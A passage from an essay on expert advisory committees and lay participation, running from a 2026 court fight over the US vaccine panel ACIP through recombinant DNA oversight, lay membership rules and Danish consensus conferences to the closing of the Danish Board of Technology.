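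The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. It relied on the short biographies on ACIP's website, and Murphy acknowledged that fuller evidence might show more relevant experience. Siri believes such evidence existed and complains that the government's lawyers hardly tried to present it. The lawyers also argued that the vaccine schedule was entirely a matter for the agency. When Murphy asked whether a court could review a recommendation to get a shot that gives people measles, the government's lawyer said it could not.

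Murphy disagreed, because several laws tie insurance cover and public health programmes to vaccines that ACIP recommends, and those provisions would be pointless if the CDC could ignore the committee. He decided that the CDC must at least consider ACIP's advice, but not whether it must always follow it.

The committee's influence raised a legal question because FACA covers only advisory bodies. In 2025 the Supreme Court noted that a similar health panel stopped being advisory when Congress made its recommendations binding. Murphy (2026), in *Scheduling Order*, asked both sides whether FACA still applied to ACIP. According to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the medical groups answered that ACIP's recommendations have no effect on insurance until the CDC's director adopts them. The groups therefore had to argue that the committee was powerful enough for its membership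 to injure them but still only advisory. Both claims can be true, and the government eventually also accepted that FACA applied.

### A narrow appeal

Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members and all the votes they had taken. He assumed for the time being that the two newest members, whom the lawsuit did not cover, were qualified. The medical groups had wanted him to forbid the committee from meeting, while the government had wanted him to remove only as many members as needed to balance it. Murphy thought choosing who stayed would amount to selecting the committee himself. He left Kennedy free to appoint a new committee and did not reinstate the 17 people Kennedy had dismissed.

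The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members, so winning would not restore their votes or the shorter schedule. At the hearing on 6 October 2026, the appeal judges seemed doubtful about the remedy. Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees, or exactly what harm this was meant to prevent, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The order gives some support to the first complaint, because in its final lines Murphy cites the law on suspending agency action when he suspends the schedule, but not when he suspends the appointments. A judge could accept everything he said about the committee's balance and still think he chose the wrong remedy.

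Kennedy's reason for not appointing a new committee is unclear. Experts cited in UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* said he was free to do so through the proper procedure. The government's lawyer, Matthew Zorn, told the appeal judges that any new panel would end up back in court. He had some grounds for concern, since the medical groups' lawyer had promised in March to challenge anything short of a qualified committee chosen through the proper process. But a panel of vaccine specialists recruited through an open call would have been hard to challenge under Murphy's reasoning.

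In late October, while the appeal was still pending, the health department asked for nominations for new vaccine advisers, according to The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags On*. The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, a group critical of vaccines that has tried to join the case. ACIP normally meets three times a year but had not met since December 2025.

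### Was this an ordinary change of advisers?

In 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's head of the Environmental Protection Agency, also dismissed the members of two of its main science panels, many of whom the previous administration had appointed. Two former advisers sued, arguing that the new panels had no members from industry, and in 2022 a federal judge refused to block the new appointments. In 2020, however, courts had struck down a rule barring scientists with grants from the agency from sitting on its panels, because the agency had not properly explained why it was abandoning its previous approach to conflicts of interest.

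These cases suggest that an American administration can usually dismiss its advisers, but gets into trouble over how it picks new ones and how it explains itself. Regan's agency had publicly invited nominations and appointed people who worked in the relevant sciences, while Kennedy's department skipped its own published procedure. The difference matters, but it may not impress people who supported Kennedy because they thought the usual procedure kept producing the same kind of committee.

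Robert Malone, one of the suspended members, argues in *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate* that voters gave the administration a mandate to reform public health and that a judge blocked it on procedural technicalities. He also sees the suspension as a way around a 2025 Supreme Court decision that limited nationwide court orders. Retsef Levi, another suspended member, told The Defender he was puzzled that a judge felt able to assess the members' qualifications.

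Levi's point is weaker than it sounds, because Murphy did not have to judge anyone's research to see that the charter required knowledge of vaccines and that the record showed none for several members. Malone's argument is stronger, because elections are supposed to change policy. But Congress is also elected, and it wrote both the balance rule and the laws that give ACIP a role. An administration that wants to end that role can ask Congress to change those laws.

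### Who pays for a new vaccine?

Murphy's order restored the older childhood schedule but left no working committee to add to it. According to Newsmax's *Vaccines in Limbo After Court Halts Advisory Panel* (2026), insurers had promised that until the end of 2026 they would keep covering every vaccine ACIP recommended as of September 2025. The lack of a committee therefore mainly affects products that regulators have approved since September 2025, or approved for new groups of people since then.

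One of these is mFLUSIVA, Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, which the Food and Drug Administration approved in August 2026 for people aged 50 and over. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes Ron Kroening, a 63-year-old with asthma whose doctor recommended the vaccine. He had trouble finding a pharmacy that stocked it, and then had to pay $40. His insurer told him this was because ACIP had not recommended it.

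The delay could last much longer than the lawsuit. Most private insurers must cover a recommended vaccine without charge, starting with the first plan year that begins at least a year after the recommendation. For plans that follow the calendar year, a recommendation in December 2026 would require cover from January 2028. If the committee waited until January 2027, insurers could hold off until January 2029, so a few weeks' delay would postpone guaranteed free cover by a year. Insurers can choose to pay sooner, and for COVID-19 vaccines a separate law requires cover within 15 days of a recommendation. Some states also forbid pharmacists to give a vaccine that ACIP has not recommended, which affects people regardless of their insurance.

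### What judges can repair

Murphy wrote that he was regulating the government's procedure, not what it could say about vaccines. Within that limit, courts can make an agency consult the committee that Congress told it to consult, choose members who know the subject and give reasons for changing course. In the frost bacteria case, the court made NIH examine a risk after 19 advisers had voted to go ahead despite it. These remedies are useful, especially where a committee lost trust because it hid its reasoning or someone tampered with its membership.

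A court can do much less when people disagree about what the committee should value. For Murphy, a "balanced" technical committee has a fair range of views among people with relevant expertise, while Siri wants a panel that gives more weight to vaccine safety than the old one did. An appeals court can decide which reading of the law is correct, but a two-year selection process will not persuade a parent who fears a rare injury more than a rare disease to trust the committee. Similarly, Wright's court could make NIH find out where the bacteria might go, but could not tell it how much ecological risk to accept for a longer growing season.

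The vaccine committee, ACIP, may have lost supporters on both sides. Dorit Reiss, a vaccine law expert cited by UA.News, thinks that confidence in the committee's independence has suffered badly and that it may not return to its old way of working without major changes. ACIP's membership plan leaves some room for views from outside medicine, listing "consumer issues" alongside paediatrics and nursing among the specialties that those choosing members should balance.

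## What changes when lay people join an expert committee?

Adding lay members to expert committees is an old remedy for lost legitimacy, and a seat for "consumer issues" on a vaccine committee is a modest version of it. A lay member may question an assumption that all the specialists share, or raise a matter that none of them sees as their job, such as the burden a precaution places on the people who have to follow it. Lay members are also meant to reassure outsiders that a profession is not judging its own work.

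One lay member may not be able to both contribute local knowledge and reassure the public. A Cumbrian hill farmer could have told a committee that fenced-in sheep lose condition, which most laypeople would not have known. But a lay member needs to have no stake in the result to reassure the public, and the farmer had a large one.

In the 1970s, a federal agency and a city council dealt with genetic engineering at the same time but used laypeople very differently.

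### The scientists' committee

In 1972 biologists first reported a way to move genes from one species into the cells of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. They often used the gut bacterium *E. coli* as the host, and some worried that they might accidentally turn a harmless strain into a dangerous one. In 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to write safety guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

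According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, that meeting brought 150 people from 15 countries to Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. They recommended going ahead with most experiments under suitable containment, which meant secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time the day after the meeting, and all 14 of its members were scientists.

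The committee agreed on draft guidelines that December, and its chairman telephoned the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, to tell him. Fredrickson could have issued them on his own authority, but he wanted a public hearing first. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalls that the chairman went back to his colleagues with drooping shoulders. The hearing was in February 1976, and the guidelines came out in June. Also in 1976, the committee gained two lay members, a professor of government and a bioethicist, whose addition it had itself suggested.

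An obvious criticism was that researchers were writing the rules for their own research. But Fredrickson came to regret that the molecular biologists had not involved enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to start an epidemic. The guidelines needed revising within six months, largely because they were too strict. Laypeople could not have supplied the missing knowledge about infection, though they might have asked who else the committee should consult.

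The larger reform came in 1978, after another public hearing. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, expanded the committee to 25 voting members and took over appointing them from the NIH's director. At least six had to know about law, professional conduct, public attitudes, the environment, public health, occupational health or a related field. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records that 14 new members joined on 29 December 1978, including six non-biologists. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and several other scientists protested because they feared laypeople would not understand the science.

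The quota for lay members was less than a quarter of the seats, and they were expected to have professional knowledge from other fields. A lawyer could therefore count as a layperson among biologists, but a bus driver would have had trouble qualifying.

Berg's fear proved exaggerated. The enlarged committee kept relaxing the rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and in 1981 it voted to exempt work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 per cent of studies used. In 1982, after two scientists proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, it voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. It is hard to credit the public members with that, since a working group chaired by a biologist had already rejected the voluntary scheme. Their presence also did not prevent the committee's thin review of the frost bacteria test.

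### From gene therapy to closure

In the mid-1980s the committee turned to experiments that put genes into people. Its members split over the first proposal in 1988, and the NIH's director asked for unanimity. One of the researchers recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that he found this strange, because even his own group almost never agreed about contentious issues. A demand for unanimity gives a lone doubter a lot of power, but also puts that person under a lot of pressure. After seeing more data, the committee approved the experiment by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. The activist Jeremy Rifkin still sued over what he called an inadequate review, and the team treated its first patient only after the NIH settled the case.

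In 1996 the NIH proposed abolishing the committee. After public comment it kept the committee but cut it from 25 members to 15 and removed its power to approve gene transfer experiments (Federal Register, 1996). *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) describes the rest of the decline. By the late 2010s only about 1 per cent of the relevant proposals needed the committee's review, and in 2019 the NIH ended those reviews. A successor with patient and public representatives discussed new biotechnologies more generally. In May 2025 officials told its members that it would close, and it met for the last time that September. The NIH's director promised that public discussion would continue through "alternative avenues" but did not make clear what they were.

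Much of this decline reflected success, since gene therapy had become routine enough for ordinary regulators to handle. Success is a weaker explanation for the later closure of the successor, whose job was to look at whatever was new.

### Cambridge appoints its own board

In the summer of 1976, Harvard was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two hearings on the plan before overflowing audiences. The NIH's guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists work through gloves in airtight cabinets. At P3, the level proposed in Cambridge, air flows only inwards. On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The moratorium was for three months according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, but six according to Talbot,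 who wrote later.

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He chose nine residents from different walks of life and different parts of the city. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two obvious alternatives. On a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two sides would have competed to sway the neutrals. Scientists would have continued the dispute on the board, because they disagreed about the hazards and most who knew the subject had already made up their minds.

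The city's health commissioner was the chairman. The other members were a former mayor who ran a heating oil business, a former councillor, a structural engineer, a community worker, a nun who served as secretary to a hospital's board, a public health nurse, an urban policy academic and a doctor. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA, according to Talbot, but they were hardly a cross-section of Cambridge. The doctor specialised in infectious diseases, expertise that Fredrickson later wished the NIH's committee had had.

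Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire scientific consultants with his approval, and could ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for laboratory plans and reports from their safety committees. Its members heard more than 75 hours of testimony.

The board reported in January 1977 that neither the risks nor the advantages of the research were properly known, according to *One city's concern*, a newspaper article from the following month. It still recommended allowing the experiments under the NIH's guidelines, with some additions. P3 work could use only specially weakened bacteria, and experiments needing stricter containment could not take place in the city. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's rules also required safety training and put laboratory technicians on the universities'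 safety committees. The technicians had a good claim to those seats because they would probably be the first people affected by an accident.

On 7 February the council voted on the board's eight proposals. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, first tried to ban the research completely. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that when this failed, he joined the other eight councillors in voting unanimously for the law, then filed an affidavit recording his opposition to it. The law also created a five-member committee to oversee the research.

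Cambridge took seven months to arrive at rules quite close to the ones scientists had already written, but a council that had split 5 to 4 over a pause had agreed on how to proceed. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both admired the board's work. Their praise is decent evidence that the board was fair and competent, but not evidence of what the city's other residents thought.

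The city also regulated laboratories that the NIH could not. The NIH's rules bound only institutions that took federal research money, and none of the bills to extend them to industry became law. Cambridge's present ordinance, in the city's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), applies the NIH's guidelines to all use of the technique in the city, including by private companies.

### A lay majority by law

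Britain went further in 1990, when Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to regulate fertility treatment and embryo research. The authority issues licences, so it is not an advisory body. HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) describe it as a public body sponsored by the health department but established by its own Act, so officials could not close it on their own.

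The Act bars three groups from serving as chair or deputy chair: current and former registered doctors, people who have been concerned with keeping or using eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, and people who have been directly involved in commissioning or funding research on them. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must come from these groups. If there are 12 other members, four or five will come from these groups and seven or eight from outside them.

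This definition of a layperson concerns a person's interests more than their knowledge. It bars a retired skin doctor who has never seen an embryo from chairing the authority, but would allow a plant geneticist to do so. That makes sense if the main fear is that a profession will protect itself. The definition also leaves enough specialists among the members to explain the work, whereas a board like Cambridge's had to rely on witnesses for that. Parliament later used a looser version for the regulator of human tissue. The schedule headed *The human tissue authority* requires that at least half of the members have never had a professional interest in the activities it oversees.

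### Do lay members speak up, and does it matter?

Lay people who are guaranteed a seat on an expert committee may still have little influence. Some of the best data come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes transcripts of its advisory committees' meetings, but they are only indirect evidence of what changes when lay people join.

Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, counted the words and votes of panel members at 49 meetings between 2011 and 2016. Three-quarters of the members were physicians and 12 per cent were statisticians. The rest, including engineers, pharmacists and bioethicists, came from outside medicine but were not laypeople. Members spoke an average of about 1,250 words. After adjustment for sex, this third group spoke 213 fewer words than physicians, and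 statisticians spoke 373 more than physicians.

The outsiders were also more likely than physicians to vote against a device rather than for it, with odds about 2.4 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 4.6). The researchers also list them among the members likely to break with the majority, but that result was not statistically significant. The FDA picks panel members to suit the device, so the panels reviewing doubtful devices may simply have included more of these experts. Still, it is plausible that people from outside a committee's main profession speak less and object more often.

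The FDA's drug committees include consumer representatives, whom the law requires, and patient representatives. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022, which had on average one of each. At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies that year. At 11 per cent, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review. These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers assumed that a group had no such donors if they could not identify any.

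Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties affected anyone's vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, does not separate the influence of non-expert members from that of the experts. At least 60 per cent of votes on FDA committees are not unanimous, so a single representative could sometimes decide a close vote, but how often that happens is unknown.

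*Analysing the landscape for prescription to non-prescription reclassification (switch) in Germany* draws on interviews about a committee that considers which medicines should need a prescription. One non-voting member described feeling "not a real member", and some non-voting members missed most of the meetings. Committee members said they wanted to hear from patients or consumers but thought the science would be too hard for a representative to follow. The Cambridge residents' experience suggests that lay people can learn difficult science, although those residents had 75 hours to do it.

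### Designing against tokenism and capture

Having only a token number of lay members is the simplest failure to fix. Specialists can easily outvote a single consumer representative, and *Consumer input into health care* warns that one or two people may not reflect consumers accurately. Reserving a fixed share of seats for lay members helps, and if they hold a majority, specialists need to persuade some of them to win a vote. This leaves fewer seats for specialists, which matters more on a committee that needs many kinds of expertise.

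Deference is harder to prevent because it can look like agreement. A lay member who cannot follow the statistics may reasonably conclude that the statistician is right. *Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes for Health Benefit Package Design*, a guide for bodies that decide which treatments public money should cover, recommends committees of 10 to 15 members who can all vote. But members need to understand a question to make good use of a vote, so the Cambridge board's time, consultants and access to documents were probably just as important. A lay chair can also help by asking specialists to repeat an explanation without seeming slow.

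After several years among specialists, lay members may also start to share their assumptions and stop asking naive questions. Fixed terms are the usual remedy, but there is little evidence of the problem. Among the FDA's device experts, Maisel-Campbell and colleagues found that each additional meeting a member had attended was associated with about 10 per cent higher odds of voting against approval, the opposite of what one would expect if long service made members less critical. Fixed terms also lose what members have learned. Cambridge lost less of this knowledge because three members of its review board came to advise the new oversight committee in December 1977 (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*).

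Some lay members already have ties to the field when they join a committee. Kanter and Mankowitz want the FDA to ask representatives directly about their advocacy groups' donors, and to publish the waivers that let people with such ties take part. On the current disclosure form, these ties belong under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2 per cent of the form. Excluding everyone with a connection would go too far, because the patients who know most about a disease often run its charities.

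None of these rules limits the person who makes the appointments. Sullivan chose all nine residents himself, and Cambridge was fortunate that he seems to have wanted a fair board. A less scrupulous official could fill the lay seats with allies, and that would be harder for a court to correct than a badly chosen expert panel. Judge Murphy could compare Kennedy's vaccine advisers with a charter that called for knowledge of vaccines, but lay members need no qualifications that a judge could check. A list of disqualifying interests, like the one in the British Act, at least gives a judge a standard to apply. Choosing the members by lot would take most of the choice away from the official.

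## How does a consensus conference work?

In a consensus conference, lay people write the whole report, and the experts they question may correct only its factual mistakes. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised Denmark's parliament, developed the method in the late 1980s from a medical procedure in which mostly experts wrote the report.

### From medical panels to lay panels

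The medical form of the consensus conference began in 1977 at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The American public's relations with the medical profession were then at a low point, according to Olszewski's *Lost in Translation* (2018). Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who had insisted on a public hearing about recombinant DNA, thought that researchers should help to judge whether medical technologies worked. The NIH programme produced more than 160 statements, according to the NIH Office of Disease Prevention's *Consensus Development Program*. It closed in 2013, when many other organisations were doing similar reviews.

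Baratz describes the NIH conferences in *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program*. A panel listened to specialists for a day and a half and then drafted a statement in private, sometimes working into the early hours of the third day. Most panel members were researchers, doctors and statisticians, and there was usually someone to represent the public. Staff searched the literature to exclude from the panel anyone who had already published a position on the topic.

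The NIH also tried to avoid topics that depended mainly on the panel's value judgements. In Weinberg's terms, it wanted questions of science, not trans-science. It did not always succeed. In 1980 its own staff said liver transplants were still largely experimental, but it held a conference on them in 1983 after heavy press coverage and pressure from Congress.

Danish medical researchers copied the format that same year. According to Jorgensen's *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark*, they put journalists, politicians and patients' representatives on the panel alongside doctors and academics. At the first conference, on the early detection of breast cancer, the panel found no evidence to justify screening all women with mammograms. The experts who had testified disagreed and were dissatisfied.

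The lay version followed in 1987, with a conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture. It kept much of the medical version's timetable, but ordinary citizens made up the panel and wrote the questions, which a planning committee had written for the medical version. The Danish Board also looked for the kind of topic the NIH avoided, where facts, ethics and government policy were hard to separate.

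### Who picks the topic?

The Danish Board of Technology asked members of parliament, companies, organisations and citizens for project ideas every year. It received 172 for 2002, according to *The Danish Board of Technology Foundation* (2010), an entry in Participedia, an online collection of public participation projects. The Board's governors normally cut the list to 20, had the staff write two pages on each, and chose six or seven projects. One or two of these became consensus conferences.

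The 11 governors held the power at this stage. The research minister appointed all of them, but had to choose seven from people nominated by trade unions, employers, local authorities, research councils and similar bodies. The law barred members of parliament from serving. These rules kept any single party from controlling the agenda, though someone with no organisation behind them could only suggest a topic and had no say in whether it was chosen.

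Sclove (2010) reports in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* that the Board preferred topics of medium scope, broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. Timing was harder to get right. Some reports reached parliament years before it considered the subject, and others arrived a few months after it had decided.

### The steering group and the panel

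The Board next appointed a steering group, typically of six to eight people. In Sclove's example, the group had an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist, someone from a public interest group and a project manager from the Board. The group checked the background paper that the citizens would read and drew up a list of possible experts.

Hamlett, in *Consensus Conferences*, thinks such a group keeps the process honest because it includes the full range of opinion. But whoever chooses the group has to know that range in advance, a difficulty Pamuk found with committees meant to represent every perspective. Sclove, who has campaigned for the method in the United States, adds that experts who disagree about a technology may still share interests. They may all want more research money, for example, or prefer to discuss technical risks because that is where they have authority.

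To find the citizens, the Board advertised in newspapers or wrote to a random sample of 2,000 people. Usually 100 to 200 people replied with a page about themselves and their reasons for applying. The staff then picked about 15 who differed in age, sex, education, work and home region, and who had no particular knowledge of the topic or interest in it.

This gave the staff considerable discretion. They could favour applicants who sounded agreeable, and even if they judged the letters fairly, they could choose only from people willing to write one. Sclove notes that the panels still included factory workers and refuse collectors.

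### Framing the question and choosing the experts

The panel spent its first preparatory weekend discussing the background paper with a neutral facilitator and beginning to write its questions, which the Board used to look for experts. At the second weekend, the citizens read more and refined the questions. They could also request experts, but only from the steering group's list, according to Blok's *Experts on public trial* (2007).

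This procedure gives citizens more control of the agenda than a focus group, where the sponsor decides what to ask. Hamlett says it gives them control of the agenda, but they read a paper that somebody else commissioned before they write their first question, and they may not think to ask for an expert they have never heard of.

Blok's study of a conference in May 2003 is the best evidence of how much this matters. The conference was about environmental economics, which puts prices on things such as clean air so that governments can compare the costs and benefits of protecting them. The subject was already political because a centre-right government had come to power in 2001 promising "more environment for money", and had set up an institute to do this kind of analysis under Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician whom many environmentalists disliked.

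The Board asked about the method's strengths and weaknesses to avoid a quarrel for or against it. The background paper opened by assuming that environmental economics would become more influential. The citizens concluded that the method could be a useful tool under certain conditions, including honesty about uncertainty and leaving ethical choices to politicians. They summed up their view as "money isn't everything—our environment is precious". Blok thinks the framing helps to explain this "yes, but". The framing didn't dictate the answer, since the panel could have rejected the method.

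Nine of the 19 experts were economists by training. None called themselves ecological economists, a rival school whose members treat the economy as part of nature and subject to its limits. Critics from other fields also spoke, and the most effective was an environmental sociologist. She proposed a discount rate of zero, which would count damage a century from now as heavily as damage today. The economists had to respond, and their answers showed that they disagreed among themselves about the right rate. The citizens' report recorded this disagreement. It also repeated, almost word for word, some of what the sociologist had said about ethics and about treating people as consumers when they are also citizens.

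The report might well have been different if the steering group had left her off the list. Blok is cautious about this because nobody can rerun the conference with other experts. He attended the public sessions, read the documents and interviewed the project coordinator, but the panel deliberated in private and left no record of its discussions, so he had to infer its reasoning from what it wrote.

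The panel also weakened its own scrutiny a little by sorting many of its questions into technical ones, which mostly went to economists, and ethical and cultural ones, which mostly went to others. But choosing a discount rate is both a technical and an ethical question, because it means deciding how much future people matter. Jasanoff found that expert committees draw the same sort of boundary, and lay people evidently do too.

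A simple safeguard would be to publish the full list of experts considered, with reasons for leaving people out, and let the panel call at least one witness from outside the list.

### Four days in parliament

The public part of the conference lasted four days and took place in the Danish parliament building. Sclove gives the timetable:

- On the first day, each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes and takes questions from the panel, and from the audience if there is time.
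- On the second day, the panel cross-examines the experts together, concentrating on gaps and disagreements. The experts then leave, and the panel starts to write.
- The panel writes throughout the third day. Hamlett says that this often goes on into the early hours of the morning.
- On the fourth day, the experts may correct outright factual errors. The panel then presents its report at a national press conference.

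During the hearing, the moderators control the timing, and most of the information comes from the experts. The citizens can't check much of it, so they also judge the experts by their employer, manner and skill at explaining. This favours good speakers, who may not know the most. Cross-examining the experts together helps, because a rival can immediately challenge a persuasive answer.

The panel then takes control, and the members who are confident, articulate and able to stay awake have the most influence. The Board's staff helped with typing and editing but left the content to the citizens.

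The final correction lets experts fix only factual errors in the report. This step is necessary because one bad mistake could discredit the whole report, but experts and citizens may disagree about what counts as a fact. If the panel wrote that a crop "harms" wild plants, a biologist might object that the evidence shows only a change in their numbers. The Danish rule was stricter than the American one. On the last morning of an NIH conference, speakers and audience members could suggest any change, and the panel then revised its draft.

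The finished reports ran to 15 to 30 pages. A 1992 report on genetically engineered animals expressed concern that patents would encourage people to treat animals, and eventually other people, as objects. It also warned that altered animals might displace wild species, but concluded that keeping engineered cows in fenced fields posed no appreciable ecological danger.

Parliament had no duty to act on any of this, though some early conferences influenced Danish law, for example on genetic screening by employers. The Board also subsidised more than 600 local debates on biotechnology in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

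### What does it cost?

The Danish medical conferences cost about $50,000 each in 1989, according to Jorgensen, with the panel and experts working unpaid. The lay version probably cost more because it added two weekends. Around 2001 the Board received a subsidy of about 13 million kroner ($1.7 million) a year and spent a third of it on technology assessment. That averaged roughly $80,000 to $95,000 for each of six or seven projects, and consensus conferences were among the more elaborate ones. *Consensus Conference*, a guide from the British participation charity Involve, rates the cost as high, partly because the event needs room for the public and the press.

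### Agreement and the people who disagree

*The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026) describes the consensus as a shared understanding that emerges from discussion, without a majority vote or bargaining. If disagreement remains, the panel can record it in the report.

Requiring agreement has advantages. A majority that needs everyone's support has to listen to the two or three people who object, and politicians find it harder to dismiss a report that 15 very different citizens have all accepted. A vote among 15 people would also be a poor measure of national opinion. If eight favour a technology and seven oppose it, replacing one person could reverse the result.

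But an agreed text can hide how members reached agreement. Suppose that 13 members want to allow a technology and two want to ban it. A vote would show the public a minority of two. Under consensus, all 15 might instead sign a sentence about proceeding with great caution. The two dissenters would have influenced the wording more than their numbers alone would have allowed, but readers would not learn that anyone wanted a ban, or why. Without a record of the private discussion, outsiders also cannot tell whether members signed because the argument persuaded them or because it was late at night and they were tired.

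Hamlett lists other hazards of group discussion. Forceful members can dominate it, repetition makes unsupported claims seem more credible, and groups tend to end up supporting the view they started with instead of moving towards the middle. He argues that trained facilitators can deal with the worst of these problems, and that most of the studies that found them were of groups without a facilitator. This is encouraging, though Hamlett has helped to organise such conferences himself. A cheaper protection would be to let any member add a signed paragraph of dissent.

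### The civic lottery

Citizens' assemblies usually rely more on chance than the Danish Board did. Their organisers use a two-stage civic lottery. They first send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people or households. They then draw the members at random from those who accept, using quotas to match the panel to the population on traits such as age, sex and education.

The quotas are there because a small group chosen purely at random can easily be unrepresentative. If a minority makes up 10 per cent of the population, each randomly chosen member has a 0.9 probability of coming from outside it, so the probability that a panel of 15 includes nobody from the minority is 0.9^15, or about 21 per cent. The probability that it includes at most one is about 55 per cent. For a panel of 100, the probability of including none is about 0.003 per cent, and the probability of including fewer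 than five is about 2 per cent.

Quotas also correct for differences in who replies. If 30 per cent of adults are graduates, and graduates are twice as likely as other people to accept an invitation, they will make up about 46 per cent of the volunteers. A quota brings their share of the seats back to 30 per cent.

Quotas work only for traits that the organisers measure. Suppose that half the population trusts the government, and that people who trust it are twice as likely to accept an invitation. If trust is unrelated to age, sex and education, a panel of 100 with perfect quotas on all three will still have about 67 members who trust the government, instead of 50. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to restore legitimacy, because the people most suspicious of official advice may be the least likely to accept. Organisers can add a quota for a relevant attitude, as Climate Assembly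 UK did in 2020 with concern about climate change, but they have to know which attitude matters. Paying members and covering childcare probably helps with people who are busy or short of money, but less with people who think the exercise is a sham.

Small panels also have too few seats to represent every combination of traits. Two sexes, four age groups, three levels of education and five regions make 120 combinations, so even a panel of 100 cannot include them all. Organisers normally match each trait separately, so a panel can have the right number of young people and the right number of non-graduates even if every young member has a degree. In a panel of 15, a minority making up 10 per cent of the population would have a proportional share of one and a half seats. If it gets one seat, that member cannot show how much people in the minority disagree with each other.

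A lottery also represents the whole population, which may not be the right group to consult. Fixdal (1997), in *Consensus conferences as ‘extended peer groups’*, discusses the idea that the citizens a decision affects should review scientific advice, and points out that it is unclear who those citizens are. A random panel of 100 British adults would almost certainly not have included a Cumbrian hill farmer. The farmers could have appeared as witnesses, but only if whoever chose the witnesses had thought of them.

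### How other lay panels differ

The consensus conference is one of several ways of having lay people examine a policy question. A citizens' jury is similar but usually does less of its work in public. In a deliberative poll, devised by the American political scientist James Fishkin, a large random sample answers a questionnaire, discusses the subject and questions experts, then answers the questionnaire again. The figures below are typical, but individual projects vary.

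| Format | Size | Selection | Days | Output | Must members agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 10 to 20 | Random letters or advertisements, then organisers choose | Two weekends, plus three or four days in public | Agreed report | They try to, but can record disagreements |
| Citizens' jury | 12 to 24 | Random invitation, usually with quotas | Two to five | Report with recommendations | No, they may vote |
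| Deliberative poll | A hundred to several hundred | Random sample | One to three | Survey results before and after discussion | No |
| Citizens' assembly | 40 to 150 | Civic lottery | Several days or weekends, sometimes over months | Recommendations, often with vote counts | No, though some require a large majority |

The *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes these methods, notes that organisers may call an assembly a jury, panel or council, depending on its size and the country. The guide draws on an OECD database that lists 733 lay panels of various kinds held between 1986 and October 2023.

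Choosing a format involves a trade-off between the number of participants and the depth of their discussion. A deliberative poll puts no pressure on anyone to agree, and its sample is large enough to indicate how the wider public might think if it knew more. But the participants mostly answer questions that somebody else wrote. Members of a consensus conference write their own questions and explain their reasons at length. Involve considers the members' control over the subject and witnesses to be the format's main advantage over juries and polls, but warns that such a small panel may leave out minorities.

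### How the Danish Board lost its place in law

Denmark set up the Board as a temporary body in 1986 and made it permanent by law in 1995. The law let the Board choose its own tasks and methods, with an emphasis on methods that directly involved the public. The Board had its own budget and could examine a technology even if no minister wanted it to.

The Board lost that position because of a budget deal. On 15 November 2011 all the parties in parliament agreed to increase a national research fund by 300 million kroner, and to cover part of the increase by ending the Board's grant, which was 10.5 million kroner that year. The bill to abolish it, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), gives no other substantial reason. Parliament passed the bill, and the Board ceased to exist as a public body on 20 June 2012.

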